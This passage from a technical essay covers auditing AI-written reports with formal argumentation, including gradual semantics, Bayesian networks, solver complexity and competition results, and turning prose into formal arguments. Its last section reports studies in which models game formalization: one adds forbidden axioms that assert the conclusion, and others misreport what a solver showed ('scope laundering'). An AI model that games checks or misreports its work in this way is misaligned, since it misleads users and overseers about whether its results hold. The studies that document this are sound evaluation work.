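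*Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues) was the first paper to study this problem for gradual semantics. One concern was online debates in which somebody repeats an argument under false identities. Identical arguments can be merged, but arguments often overlap only in part. *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) therefore adds a step that discounts similar attackers before combining them. In the paper's example, three attackers each have strength 1. The first two make the same point in different words, and the third overlaps with them to a degree α. One possible adjustment counts the first in full, ignores the second, and counts 1 − α of the third. Under the semantics used there, the target's strength is then 1/(3 − α), compared with 1/4 without the adjustment. Treating supporters the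 same way would ignore the newspaper article and return our claim to 0.572.

Comparing arguments two at a time is not always enough to determine how many distinct premises they rest on. Amgoud and colleagues describe three arguments with three premises each, in which every pair shares one premise. The arguments rest on seven distinct premises if all the pairs share the same one, but six if each pair shares a different one.

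The measure of similarity also has to track sources rather than wording. Two people who independently saw dead fish may give nearly identical statements, yet each statement adds evidence. The newspaper article and the sensor log may look nothing alike, even if the newspaper took its figure from the log. The auditor has to find out where the figure came from in the second step of the audit.

### Bayesian networks

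Probability theory can represent a shared source, but it needs more information. Suppose we start with even odds that the discharge killed the fish, and a high reading is four times as likely if it did as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the reading raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If we treat the article as a second, independent reading, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, which is the same mistake as before. But if we know that the newspaper copied the sensor's figure, the article is equally likely given the reading whether or not the discharge killed the fish, so the probability stays at 0.8.

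A *Bayesian network* records such dependences in a graph without cycles. Each node is a variable, and the variables with arrows leading into it are its parents. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In the river case, the article's parent is the sensor reading, and the reading's parents are the ammonia level and the sensor's condition. If each of these variables has two possible values, the reading's table needs four probabilities, including how often a faulty sensor reads high in clean water. Each additional two-valued parent doubles the table. Once someone enters the observations, software computes the probabilities of the other variables.

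This work has two benefits that an argument graph lacks. If either the discharge or warm, oxygen-poor water could have killed the fish, evidence of warm water lowers the probability that the discharge did it, even if nobody thinks of the objection and draws an arrow for it. The resulting probabilities also have a definite meaning that people can test, since about 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be true.

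DF-QuAD's numbers can only partly be read as probabilities. If A, B and C were each sound with a probability equal to their base strength, independently of one another, then A would be sound and undefeated with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.744, which is the strength DF-QuAD calculates for A. But at the claim, DF-QuAD subtracts the attack from the support, which is not a rule of probability.

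Prakken, Bex and Mackor, in *Editors’ Review and Introduction*, collect the objections that critics have raised to using probabilities as evidence in criminal cases:

- The numbers are usually missing, because there are no data or because experts and judges cannot or will not estimate them.
- A probability of 50% says much more than "I don't know".
- A probability based on a large body of evidence is better justified than the same probability based on a small part of it, and a single number does not show the difference.
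- People without training find Bayesian reasoning difficult, may neglect evidence that is hard to quantify, and may mistake a number for objectivity.

Lawyers are already familiar with arguments and objections, and an argument graph can show where an inference is open to doubt without any numbers. But adding base strengths brings back several of these problems. The claim in our example has a strength of 0.5 both when there is no evidence and when A and D balance exactly. A defender of Bayesian networks can add that the auditor who gave A a strength of 0.8 also made a judgement about faulty sensors but did not write it down.

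Several researchers have compared the methods on one Dutch manslaughter case. A court convicted a man of killing his wife during a walk near Simonshaven. He said somebody had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. Evidence later emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area, but investigators found nothing to link him to this death, and the husband lost his appeal. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case Using Bayesian Networks* (2019) relied on subjective judgements for both the network's structure and its probabilities. Prakken's ASPIC+ analysis listed the issues on which the choice between two conflicting arguments would affect the verdict, but gave no verdict on guilt. An auditor can use such a list to decide what to investigate next. A network can also estimate how much each answer would matter, if its probabilities are sound. Prakken and colleagues say that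 neither the probabilities nor the preferences between arguments in these studies have any objective status.

Others have tried to combine the two approaches. In *Capturing Critical Questions in Bayesian Network Fragments*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2015) build common patterns of argument, and the standard questions that test them, into the structure of a network. In *Graduality in Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, Spaans and Doder (2023) treat the argument graph as uncertain and calculate the probability of each strength an argument could have. In *Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation*, Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2019) keep the network for the calculation and use argumentation to record and resolve disputes about how to build it. They based their method on a real disagreement between two forensic experts. This method would suit an audit,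 since an objection such as "the newspaper is not an independent source" is itself a defeasible argument about how to build the network.

### The lottery paradox

An auditor who has to act on a report must eventually accept some claims. The *lottery paradox* shows that accepting a claim because its probability is high enough can go wrong, even though this seems a good reason. Prakken's *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference* describes a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize.

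1. It is rational to accept a statement that is highly probable.
2. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so it is rational to accept, of each ticket, that it will lose.
3. It is certain that exactly one ticket will win.
4. It is rational to accept whatever follows deductively from statements that it is rational to accept.
5. It is therefore rational to accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts 3.

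Long reports have the same problem. If a report makes 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, an auditor could reasonably accept any one of them, but the chance that all are true is only about 37%.

Standard ASPIC+ cannot accept all million statements that a ticket will lose, because its rationality postulates require accepted conclusions to be consistent and to include whatever strictly follows from them. Suppose we enter each "this ticket will lose" as an ordinary premise and statement 3 as an axiom. For any ticket, statement 3 and the premises about the other 999,999 strictly imply that it will win, which undermines the premise that it will lose. Without preferences, the grounded extension contains none of the million premises, and each preferred extension implies that a different ticket will win.

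Pollock accepted this result and held that we should not believe that any particular ticket will lose. Prakken objects that we would then have to give up many statements that seem clearly acceptable. Henry Kyburg rejected the principle that we may always join accepted statements, but people often do join them, and it seems too strong to call this always irrational. David Makinson took a middle position, allowing conjunctions of up to a moderate number of statements.

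Prakken's variant of ASPIC+ allows such a position. A strict step preserves truth, but the doubts about its premises add up, so its conclusion can be less acceptable than any single premise. Prakken therefore lets an argument rank below each of the fallible arguments it combines, and lets other arguments rebut a strict step that combines two or more fallible arguments. An extension still cannot contain a statement and its negation. But the requirements to accept what strictly follows, and to avoid contradictions derivable by strict rules, apply only to sets with at most one fallible argument.

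In Prakken's illustration, an argument is weaker than another if it uses over 600,000 more uncertain premises. Every preferred extension then accepts that all the lottery tickets in a group will lose if the group has fewer than 200,000 tickets. Some extensions accept this for groups of between 200,000 and 800,000, and none do for larger groups. With a suitable ordering, an auditor could accept each of a report's 100 claims without accepting that the report contains no errors. The 600,000 is only an example, and Prakken leaves open how to choose the ordering on principle.

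He also notes that the paradox does not arise if acceptance is a matter of degree. A QBAF therefore avoids it, unless someone applies a threshold such as 0.5 and uses the claims that pass as premises for further deductions.

### Where the base strengths come from

*Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies gradual semantics to online discussions, calls the choice of initial strengths "critical yet underexplored". In Freedman and colleagues' system, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, then rates each from 0% to 100%. The prompt specifies a single number for both how well the argument supports or refutes the claim and whether it is accurate. A rating of 0.8 for A could therefore mean that the reading is certainly genuine but only moderately relevant, or that it is doubtful but would be decisive if genuine. Han and colleagues can separate the two by giving the argument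 a base strength and its link to the claim a weight.

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base strength of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength. This lets users correct the system predictably. In one example, a user lowers the base strength of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict changes from "false" to "true", which is correct. But a user with a bad reason could overturn a correct verdict just as easily.

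Base strengths are *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the arguments rated 0.8 are sound. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obtaining them. One asked the model for the strength directly, and the other three had it generate ten samples and measured how closely they agreed in meaning. Asking directly gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings, counting one tie.

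Zhou and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, the average squared difference between a claim's final strength and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Asking directly scored between 0.135 and 0.353. It did worse than 0.25 in 11 of the 36 combinations, all involving Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, while GPT-4o mini beat 0.25 every time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such ratings can be well calibrated, but they tested only the final claims. They did not check whether the individual arguments were sound, so errors in two base strengths could cancel out. They also ran each experiment only once, on models that were small even then, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

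Ratings can also be too similar to be useful. *ARGORA* (2026) points out that inflated scores fall within a narrow range, which makes the arguments harder to distinguish under the semantics. If a model rated all four arguments in the river case at 0.9, the claim would end at 0.460 rather than 0.572, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 would reverse its verdict.

Some systems try to spread the ratings out or make them more consistent. *ARGORA* averages a model's ratings for relevance, evidence and logic, and excludes 0 and 1 because extreme values can make the rest of the graph irrelevant. *ART* (2026) has a model compare arguments in pairs, on the grounds that this is easier than rating each one alone. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) derives base strengths from people's rankings of the arguments. These methods may rank the arguments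 better, but the numbers can still be uncalibrated even if the ranking is correct.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes its argument strengths as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". In its basic implementation, the agent that writes an argument also sets the argument's base strength. The paper's formula gives an argument with no attackers or supporters a final strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if its base strength is 0, so a strength of 0.6 means something different there than in DF-QuAD.

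An auditor can at least check how far a base strength would have to move to change the verdict. In the river case, the claim falls below 0.5 if the witness's strength exceeds 0.744. The witness was rated at 0.6, so the verdict depends on whether the rater could distinguish testimony of that strength from testimony with a strength of 0.75.

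## How much computation does an audit need?

A program can calculate DF-QuAD strengths in a single pass through a graph without cycles, taking each argument after its attackers and supporters. Other verdicts may require a search through sets of arguments, and each new argument doubles the number of sets. Thirty arguments have 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion, which a program testing a million a second would take 18 minutes to search. With 60 arguments, the same search would take more than 36,000 years.

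Computing the grounded extension requires no such search. Each application of the characteristic function either adds an argument or ends the calculation, so a graph of 30 arguments takes at most 30 applications. Such a graph has at most 900 attacks, and any computer can go through all of them 30 times almost instantly.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work can grow, in the worst case, as the input gets larger.

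- *P* contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³.
- *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, compare this to a Sudoku puzzle, which is slow to solve but quick to check. The standard example is *satisfiability* (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true.
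- *coNP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. One example is whether a formula is true under every assignment, since a single assignment that makes it false settles the matter.
- The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* contains the classes Σ₂ and Π₂. A "yes" to a Σ₂ question has a short proof, but checking it may require answers to further NP questions. Π₂ is the same for "no". Formally, as *Facets in Argumentation* (2025) defines it, Σ₂ is NP with an oracle, a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step.

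A question is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for the whole class. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no polynomial method exists for any NP-complete question.

The table shows the computational complexity of each formalism. The results for argumentation frameworks come from *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019), and the result for defeasible logic comes from *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*. Georg Gottlob proved the results for default logic in 1992, and *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) restates them. The results for defeasible logic and default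 logic are for their propositional forms, which have no variables.

| Formalism | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic | What are all the conclusions? | linear time |
| Grounded semantics | Is the argument in the extension? | P-complete |
| Preferred semantics | Is it in some extension? | NP-complete |
| Preferred semantics | Is it in every extension? | Π₂-complete |
| Stable semantics | Is it in some extension? | NP-complete |
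| Stable semantics | Is it in every extension? | coNP-complete |
| Default logic | Is there an extension? | Σ₂-complete |
| Default logic | Is the statement in some extension? | Σ₂-complete |
| Default logic | Is the statement in every extension? | Π₂-complete |

### Why skeptical acceptance can be harder

To prove that some preferred extension contains A, it is enough to produce an admissible set that contains A, because every admissible set in a finite graph is part of some preferred extension. A program can quickly check that the set is admissible. In the river case, {A, C} is such a set.

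To prove that A is *not* in every preferred extension, we need to find a preferred extension without A. An admissible set without A is not enough. Before the witness comes forward, for example, {C} is admissible and lacks A, but the only preferred extension is {A, C}. Deciding skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics therefore involves a search for a candidate set and, within it, a second search for a larger admissible set that contains the candidate. Gaggl and colleagues list the check that no such larger set exists as coNP-complete.

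Stable semantics avoids the inner search because a program can check whether a candidate is stable by going through the attacks. One stable extension without A is therefore a short proof that A is not skeptically accepted.

In default logic, even credulous acceptance is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because checking a candidate extension requires deciding whether some formulas follow from others, which is itself coNP-complete. Dung's translation of default theories into argumentation frameworks doesn't remove this work, since deriving the arguments still requires deduction. *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* (Stillman, 1992) shows that credulous and skeptical reasoning remain complete for Σ₂ and Π₂, respectively, even when all defaults are normal. Beyersdorff and colleagues found that theories whose formulas contain only "and" and "or" always have exactly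 one extension, but such theories cannot express exceptions, and determining what the extension contains is still coNP-complete. The fish report is easy because its formulas are so short that each consistency check is trivial.

### Why defeasible logic is fast

When two defaults conflict, default logic can apply either one, so a program may have to explore both possibilities. Defeasible logic applies neither unless one is superior, so a program doesn't have to explore alternatives.

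The algorithm in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* first rewrites the theory so that it has no defeaters and no superiority relation. It then simplifies the rules by deleting each statement it proves from the premises of every rule, and deleting every rule with a premise it has proved unprovable. A rule with no premises left supports its conclusion, and the algorithm then checks the status of the opposite conclusion. Since it deletes each premise and each rule at most once, the total work is proportional to the length of the theory. Team defeat adds no significant work because the algorithm records only a fixed number of facts about each statement. The initial rewriting adds many rules and statements, which slowed the program considerably in early tests, though only by a constant factor.

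Variables can greatly increase the computation an audit needs. The rule "if sensor X is overdue, X is unreliable" stands for one propositional rule per sensor, and with a hundred sensors, a rule with three sensor variables stands for a million. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) shows that reasoning in one version of defeasible logic is linear for propositional theories but exponential for arbitrary ones. In default logic with variables and quantifiers, all three questions in the table are undecidable, so no program can answer any of them correctly in every case.

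### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The classes describe the worst case, and many graphs are much easier. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (2011) lists four kinds of graph for which acceptance takes only polynomial time:

- graphs without cycles;
- graphs without cycles of even length;
- symmetric graphs, in which every attack is mutual;
- bipartite graphs, in which we can divide the arguments into two groups so that every attack runs from one group to the other.

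A program can quickly recognize all four kinds. The river graph is bipartite, with A and C on one side and B and D on the other. The graph of any dispute between two parties who never contradict themselves is also bipartite. The graph in which Ann, Bo and Cy accuse one another and Dan belongs to the second kind, because its only cycle has length three.

Even in other graphs, a program can often avoid the full search for skeptical acceptance. Kuhlmann and Thimm describe two shortcuts in *The KWT Benchmark Generator for ICCMA 2025*. Any argument in the grounded extension is also in every preferred extension, and any argument that an admissible set attacks is missing from at least one preferred extension. The second shortcut shows that A is not skeptically accepted in the river case, since {D} is admissible and attacks A. In a set of competition graphs from 2017, most of the arguments skeptically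 accepted under preferred semantics were in the grounded extension. Kuhlmann and Thimm wrote their generator to produce graphs where these shortcuts fail, because tests on easier graphs barely measure how well a program handles the full search.

Lance Fortnow makes a similar point about SAT in his Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he says that P and NP may differ even though SAT solvers work well on the problems people care about. A theoretical advance can likewise leave practice unchanged. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard form of SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it too, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive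 search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store. The result also leaves P versus NP open. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of it, then raised it to 96% after a proof about a related algebraic problem.

### Building the arguments

These results assume the graph is given. In ASPIC+, a program first has to build the arguments from rules, and there can be exponentially many arguments.

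Suppose a report reaches its conclusion in 20 steps, and at each step either of two pieces of evidence is enough to continue. Forty rules can express this, but each argument for the conclusion uses one of the two pieces at each step, so there are 2²⁰ arguments, more than a million. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the grounded extension is slow on a graph with that many arguments.

Solvers can avoid listing the arguments by working on the rules. Odekerken, in *Argumentation benchmarks from the wild*, uses a translation from ASPIC+ into assumption-based argumentation that replaces each defeasible rule with two strict rules and an assumption. In the river case, the rule w ⇒ ¬k (if a witness saw dead fish earlier, the discharge did not kill them) becomes

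- w, "the rule holds" → ¬k
- k → "the rule does not hold"

where "the rule holds" is the assumption. The 40 rules of the long report become 80 rules and 40 assumptions, and a solver looks for acceptable sets of assumptions instead of building a million arguments. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case, but its input stays small.

The explosion may also be rare in practice. Odekerken generated theories similar in structure to the 43-rule theory that the Dutch police use for fraud reports. The resulting graphs were typically small compared with the theories, because many rules had premises that the evidence did not supply. However, her theories contain no undercutters or uncertain premises, so she did not test arguments like B and C. An AI report that cites several sources for every claim could also produce many more arguments than a citizen's fraud report.

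### How solvers search

Most of the best solvers for preferred and stable semantics translate the question into SAT and use a general SAT solver. Stable semantics leaves no argument undecided, so the labelling rules reduce to one condition per argument. The river case gives four conditions:

- C is in.
- B is in if and only if C is out.
- A is in if and only if B and D are out.
- D is in if and only if A is out.

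A SAT solver will return either {A, C} or {C, D}. To check whether A is in every stable extension, we add the condition that A is out. The solver then returns {C, D}, which is a counterexample. If it had found no solution, A would have been in every stable extension.

Preferred semantics usually takes several solver calls. The program finds an admissible set, uses the solver to look for a larger one, and repeats this until none exists. If the resulting preferred extension contains A, the program has to look for another that doesn't.

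An alternative is *answer set programming*, where the programmer writes rules that describe a solution and a general solver finds the sets that satisfy them. *Making Use of Advances in Answer-Set Programming for Abstract Argumentation Systems* (2011) applies it to preferred semantics and several others. Dung wrote his evaluation unit as two clauses, which are already almost such a program.

### The 2025 solver competition

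The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) compares solvers on a shared set of problems. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describes the 2025 edition. Its main track used 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments, and allowed 1,200 seconds of processor time and 32 gigabytes of memory per problem. The organizers randomly chose which argument solvers had to evaluate, excluding arguments that attack themselves or have no attackers. Grounded semantics has not been a task since 2021.

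The scores are PAR-2 averages, not average running times. A solved question counts as the seconds it took, and an unsolved one counts as 2,400 seconds, twice the time limit. A solver that answered 305 of the 322 questions instantly and failed on the other 17 would score about 127, the same as one that took 127 seconds on every question. The last column of the table gives the largest number of failures consistent with each score. The scores are from the slides and ICCMA's *Results and Data*.

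| Task | Leading solver | PAR-2 score | Unsolved graphs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in some preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 88.2 | 11 |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 127.2 | 17 |
| Is it in some stable extension? | Fudge | 72.9 | 9 |
| Is it in every stable extension? | Fudge | 103.2 | 13 |
| Find a preferred extension | Fudge | 97.7 | 13 |
| Find a stable extension, if there is one | Scallop | 99.0 | 13 |

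The leading solvers therefore answered at least about 95% of the questions, even for the Π₂-complete task. Scores were lower for skeptical than for credulous acceptance under both semantics, but the difference is far smaller than one might expect from the complexity classes.

A solver that reported an argument as credulously accepted also had to print a set that showed this, and one that denied skeptical acceptance had to print a counterexample. An auditor should ask for the same evidence because a second, simpler program can use it to check the answer, and a biologist can read a counterexample such as {C, D} as a position that someone could defend.

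A separate track allowed only 60 seconds and admitted solvers that might give wrong answers. The best of these solvers got between 304 and 310 of the 322 right on each of the four acceptance questions in the table. An auditor has little reason to risk a wrong answer when exact solvers do about as well within 20 minutes.

The track for assumption-based argumentation had 320 problems, and ASPforABA, which uses answer set programming, won all six tasks. Its scores ranged from 162.1 for finding a stable extension to 343.6 for skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics. The score of 343.6 implies that it left at most 45 problems unsolved on that task. Of the 320 problems, 120 came from a generator designed to produce hard ones. Apostolakis and colleagues describe another 120, from Odekerken's generator, as "computationally simple" for the competition's tasks. Odekerken had already written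 that graphs this small should not need state-of-the-art solvers.

### Recomputing after new evidence

An auditor has to repeat the calculation whenever new evidence arrives. With a few dozen arguments, the program can recompute everything. In a larger graph, it can recompute only part of the graph under grounded and preferred semantics, because a new argument can affect only the arguments it reaches through a chain of attacks. The witness in the river case can change the status of A but not of B or C. Stable semantics lacks this property, so three witnesses who attack one another in a cycle could remove every stable extension from a graph about fish, even if their dispute is unrelated to the fish.

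ICCMA's track for changing frameworks had two entrants, Scallop and mu-toksia. Each problem was a series of questions about a graph that changed between them, so the scores are not comparable with those of the main track. Scallop beat mu-toksia on credulous acceptance under preferred semantics (354.8 to 450.0, where lower is better) and on both stable tasks (263.2 to 427.6 for credulous acceptance and 238.7 to 510.9 for skeptical). The result for skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is unclear. Scallop's score is 229.6 in the slides but 2,348.9 on the results page, while mu-toksia's is 581.0 in both, and the two solvers disagreed about one problem. Wallner (2026), in *ICCMA 2025*, says that the final results were "slightly updated" from the first presentation, but a slight update is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

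It is harder to work out in advance whether new evidence could change a verdict. Odekerken reports that the police application needed this to choose which questions to ask and when to stop. If each of 20 facts might or might not turn up, there are about a million possible sets of evidence, and a program that checked them one by one would have to evaluate a graph for each. Finding the smallest repair that would change a verdict is hard for the same reason, because the number of possible combinations of edits also grows exponentially.

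### Solving or formalizing?

Computing time should not limit an audit that uses grounded semantics or propositional defeasible logic if it has few enough rules for a person to read. Preferred and stable semantics are practical for most graphs with a few hundred arguments, but the solver may run out of time on a particular graph. If it does, the auditor can still report the grounded extension. Default logic is practical if the formulas are as simple as those in the fish report. The competition is only indirect evidence for these judgements, because most of its graphs were randomly generated rather than drawn from written arguments.

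The legal dispute over Deborah Laufer, described earlier, better shows where an auditor's time would go. The grounded extension of its 40 arguments takes at most 40 rounds to compute, and the smallest graph the competition allowed had more than twice as many arguments. Comparing each of the 132 arguments, attacks and support relations with the briefs would take a lawyer 11 hours at five minutes each, and a faster solver would not reduce that time.

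## Can an AI's prose be turned into a formal argument without distortion?

In the Laufer case, the 11 hours would go into checking a language model's translation of the briefs into arguments and attacks. *Argument mining* means finding the claims in a text and the relations between them. *Argument reconstruction* also supplies what the writer left unsaid. *Autoformalization* is translation into a formal language by a program. *ARGUS* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava, 2026) describes a tool that extracts arguments with a language model, builds an argumentation framework and calls a solver. A user of such a tool could get a verdict on a text without looking at the translation.

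Suppose an AI system writes this about the river:

> The factory's discharge certainly killed the fish. A sensor below the outfall read high ammonia that afternoon. It was overdue for calibration, but it had passed a check that morning. A resident says she saw dead fish the day before the discharge, though she may have the date wrong.

### Five decisions and five mistakes

A careful translation into ASPIC+ keeps the letters used earlier (r for the high reading, o for the overdue calibration, p for the passed check, w for the resident's statement, k for the conclusion that the discharge killed the fish). It adds h, that the ammonia really was high, and s, that the ammonia came from the discharge. The paragraph never states s, but the argument needs it. With r, o, p, w and s as ordinary premises, the rules are

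- d₁: r ⇒ h
- d₂: o ⇒ ¬d₁
- d₃: p ⇒ ¬d₂
- d₄: w ⇒ ¬k
- d₅: h, s ⇒ k

As before, grounded semantics leaves k undecided unless someone adds a preference. The paragraph is worded much more confidently, but it gives no reason to believe the sensor over the resident.

Each step of the translation can change this verdict. The first step is to find the claims. A translator who drops the words "a resident says" will record it as a certain fact that there were dead fish the day before. The discharge cannot have killed fish that were already dead, so a strict rule leads from this fact to ¬k. Nothing can attack that argument, so the program rejects k.

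The second step is to supply unstated premises. Suppose the translator sees that the source of the ammonia matters and writes d₅ as "if the factory's ammonia was high, the discharge killed the fish", but leaves d₁ concluding that "the river's ammonia was high". A reader connects the two phrases without noticing, but a program treats them as unrelated symbols. As a result, d₅ never applies, there is no argument for k, and the program accepts the resident's argument because nothing opposes it.

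Next, the translator has to mark each rule as strict or defeasible. The word "certainly" suggests making d₅ strict. ASPIC+ does not allow an argument to rebut the conclusion of a strict rule, so the reading now attacks the resident's argument, which cannot attack back, and the program accepts k. Adding the transpositions of d₅ restores the tie, but the resident's statement then also counts against h, the claim that the ammonia was high.

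The fourth step is to identify the attacks. "She may have the date wrong" is a possible objection, given without evidence. If the translator enters it as a premise that undercuts d₄, the resident's argument fails and the program accepts k. The fifth step is to set preferences. Another translator might read the same words as ranking the resident below the sensor, and the program would again accept k.

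| Step | Mistake | Verdict on k |
|---|---|---|
| (careful translation) | none | undecided |
| Find claims | testimony entered as fact | rejected |
| Supply unstated premises | two names for one claim | rejected |
| Mark rules | "certainly" read as strict, no transpositions | accepted |
| Identify attacks | possible objection entered as established | accepted |
| Set preferences | a doubt read as a ranking | accepted |

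None of these mistakes would produce an error message, because each gives the solver a well-formed theory.

### Invented and altered premises

Models make similar mistakes when they translate into deductive logic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to prove or refute. The models wrote axioms and proofs in Lean, which cannot check that the axioms match the English. When a model wrote both in one pass, 87% to 99% of its outputs compiled, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof. A language model used as a judge classified 95 of 124 wrong proofs as using faithful translations.

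The results were worse when the researchers fixed the axioms in a first stage and asked for the proof in a second. GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, although its instructions forbade any change. Of the 105 additions that the researchers analysed, 59 stated the conclusion to be proved. These additions tended to follow failed attempts at a proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. Its errors were mistranslated premises in the first stage, which comparing the two stages cannot reveal.

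In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs an unstated premise, that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the stated premise faithfully, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the stated premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The judge missed this. In the river paragraph, the same mistake would be to translate the second sentence as "a sensor detected the factory's ammonia", which hides s.

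Human writers leave out connecting premises too, and readers fill them in. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from a collection of confidentiality agreements according to whether a clause strictly implies or contradicts a given statement. They found that 89 examples that earlier annotators had labelled as implied or contradicted were neither. For example, one clause requires the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This does not strictly imply that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose.

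Wang and colleagues told five models to write out such assumptions. The models often left out necessary assumptions and added unfounded ones. In one example, a clause about returning materials on request was given extra axioms about permissions and about duties that outlive the contract. The models also presented answers as results of the formal code when running that code in the solver showed that the clause did not settle the question. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% when its invalid code is excluded). An auditor should therefore run the solver directly and not rely on a model's account of the solver's output. Accuracy scores would not have exposed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers matched the labels 83.0% of the time when it reasoned over the formulas itself, and 74.5% when the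 solver did.

Both studies used classical logic, so their percentages do not transfer to ASPIC+ or defeasible logic. The kinds of error they found do transfer, because a model can invent or alter a premise whichever logic it translates into. In one test, Kim and colleagues asked the models to prove each conclusion and, separately, to refute it, and treated success at both as a sign of an unfaithful translation. That test does not transfer, because in a defeasible formalism it is normal to have arguments for both a conclusion and its negation.

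### What changes with a defeasible target

A defeasible formalism is easier to translate into because the translator need not list every exception. In deductive logic, the translator must either add premises to an argument like the one about the sensor until it becomes valid, or declare it invalid. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier reconstruction program recast 80.6% of inductive arguments as deductive ones. The paper illustrates an overgeneralized premise with a text that says one medicine reduces cold symptoms, which is reconstructed as "all medicines reduce cold symptoms".

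The program GAAR makes inductive arguments valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. It scored 100% for validity, but this means little to an auditor, because adding a premise of this form would make any argument valid. In ASPIC+, the added premise becomes a defeasible rule, and the auditor can ask what would block it. GAAR also deletes premises that aren't used in any proof of the conclusion. In the river paragraph, this would remove the overdue calibration, the morning check and the resident, leaving only the case against the factory.

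Contradictory premises can also do less harm in ASPIC+ than in Lean. Seven of Kim and colleagues' problems turned out to have contradictory premises, from which Lean can prove anything. In ASPIC+, such a conflict can leave unrelated conclusions unaffected if the strict rules do not include all of classical logic.

The translator has to specify which arguments attack which and which are stronger, but texts seldom state either. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested a step-by-step system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found the main conclusion in 92.5% of them and matched 80.6% of the scored relations. Two annotators rated its handling of undercutters 2.90 out of 3, but this is weak evidence because only eight of the arguments contained any. On student essays, where scoring required exact matches with the annotated passages, it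 almost completely failed to link claims, with an F1 score of 0.41 out of 100. The score rose to 22.88 when the researchers supplied the claims, so much of the failure came from identifying them.

That system also forbids cycles in its graphs, because a conclusion should not support its own premises. This makes sense for support, but two arguments that rebut each other form a cycle of attacks. If someone passed the system's attack arrows directly to a solver, the resident's statement would attack the conclusion, the conclusion would not attack it back, and the solver would reject k.

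*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs could translate the complaints part of an Australian telecommunications code into a defeasible logic with obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The best configurations reproduced 36 of an expert's 52 rules, counting a rule only if both its conditions and its conclusion matched in meaning. The score is partly unfair to the models, because some of the extra rules they wrote had a basis in the code, and the models (GPT-4o, o3 and others of that time) are now old. But the test also left out the hardest part, the superiority relation, because it seldom occurred in the data.

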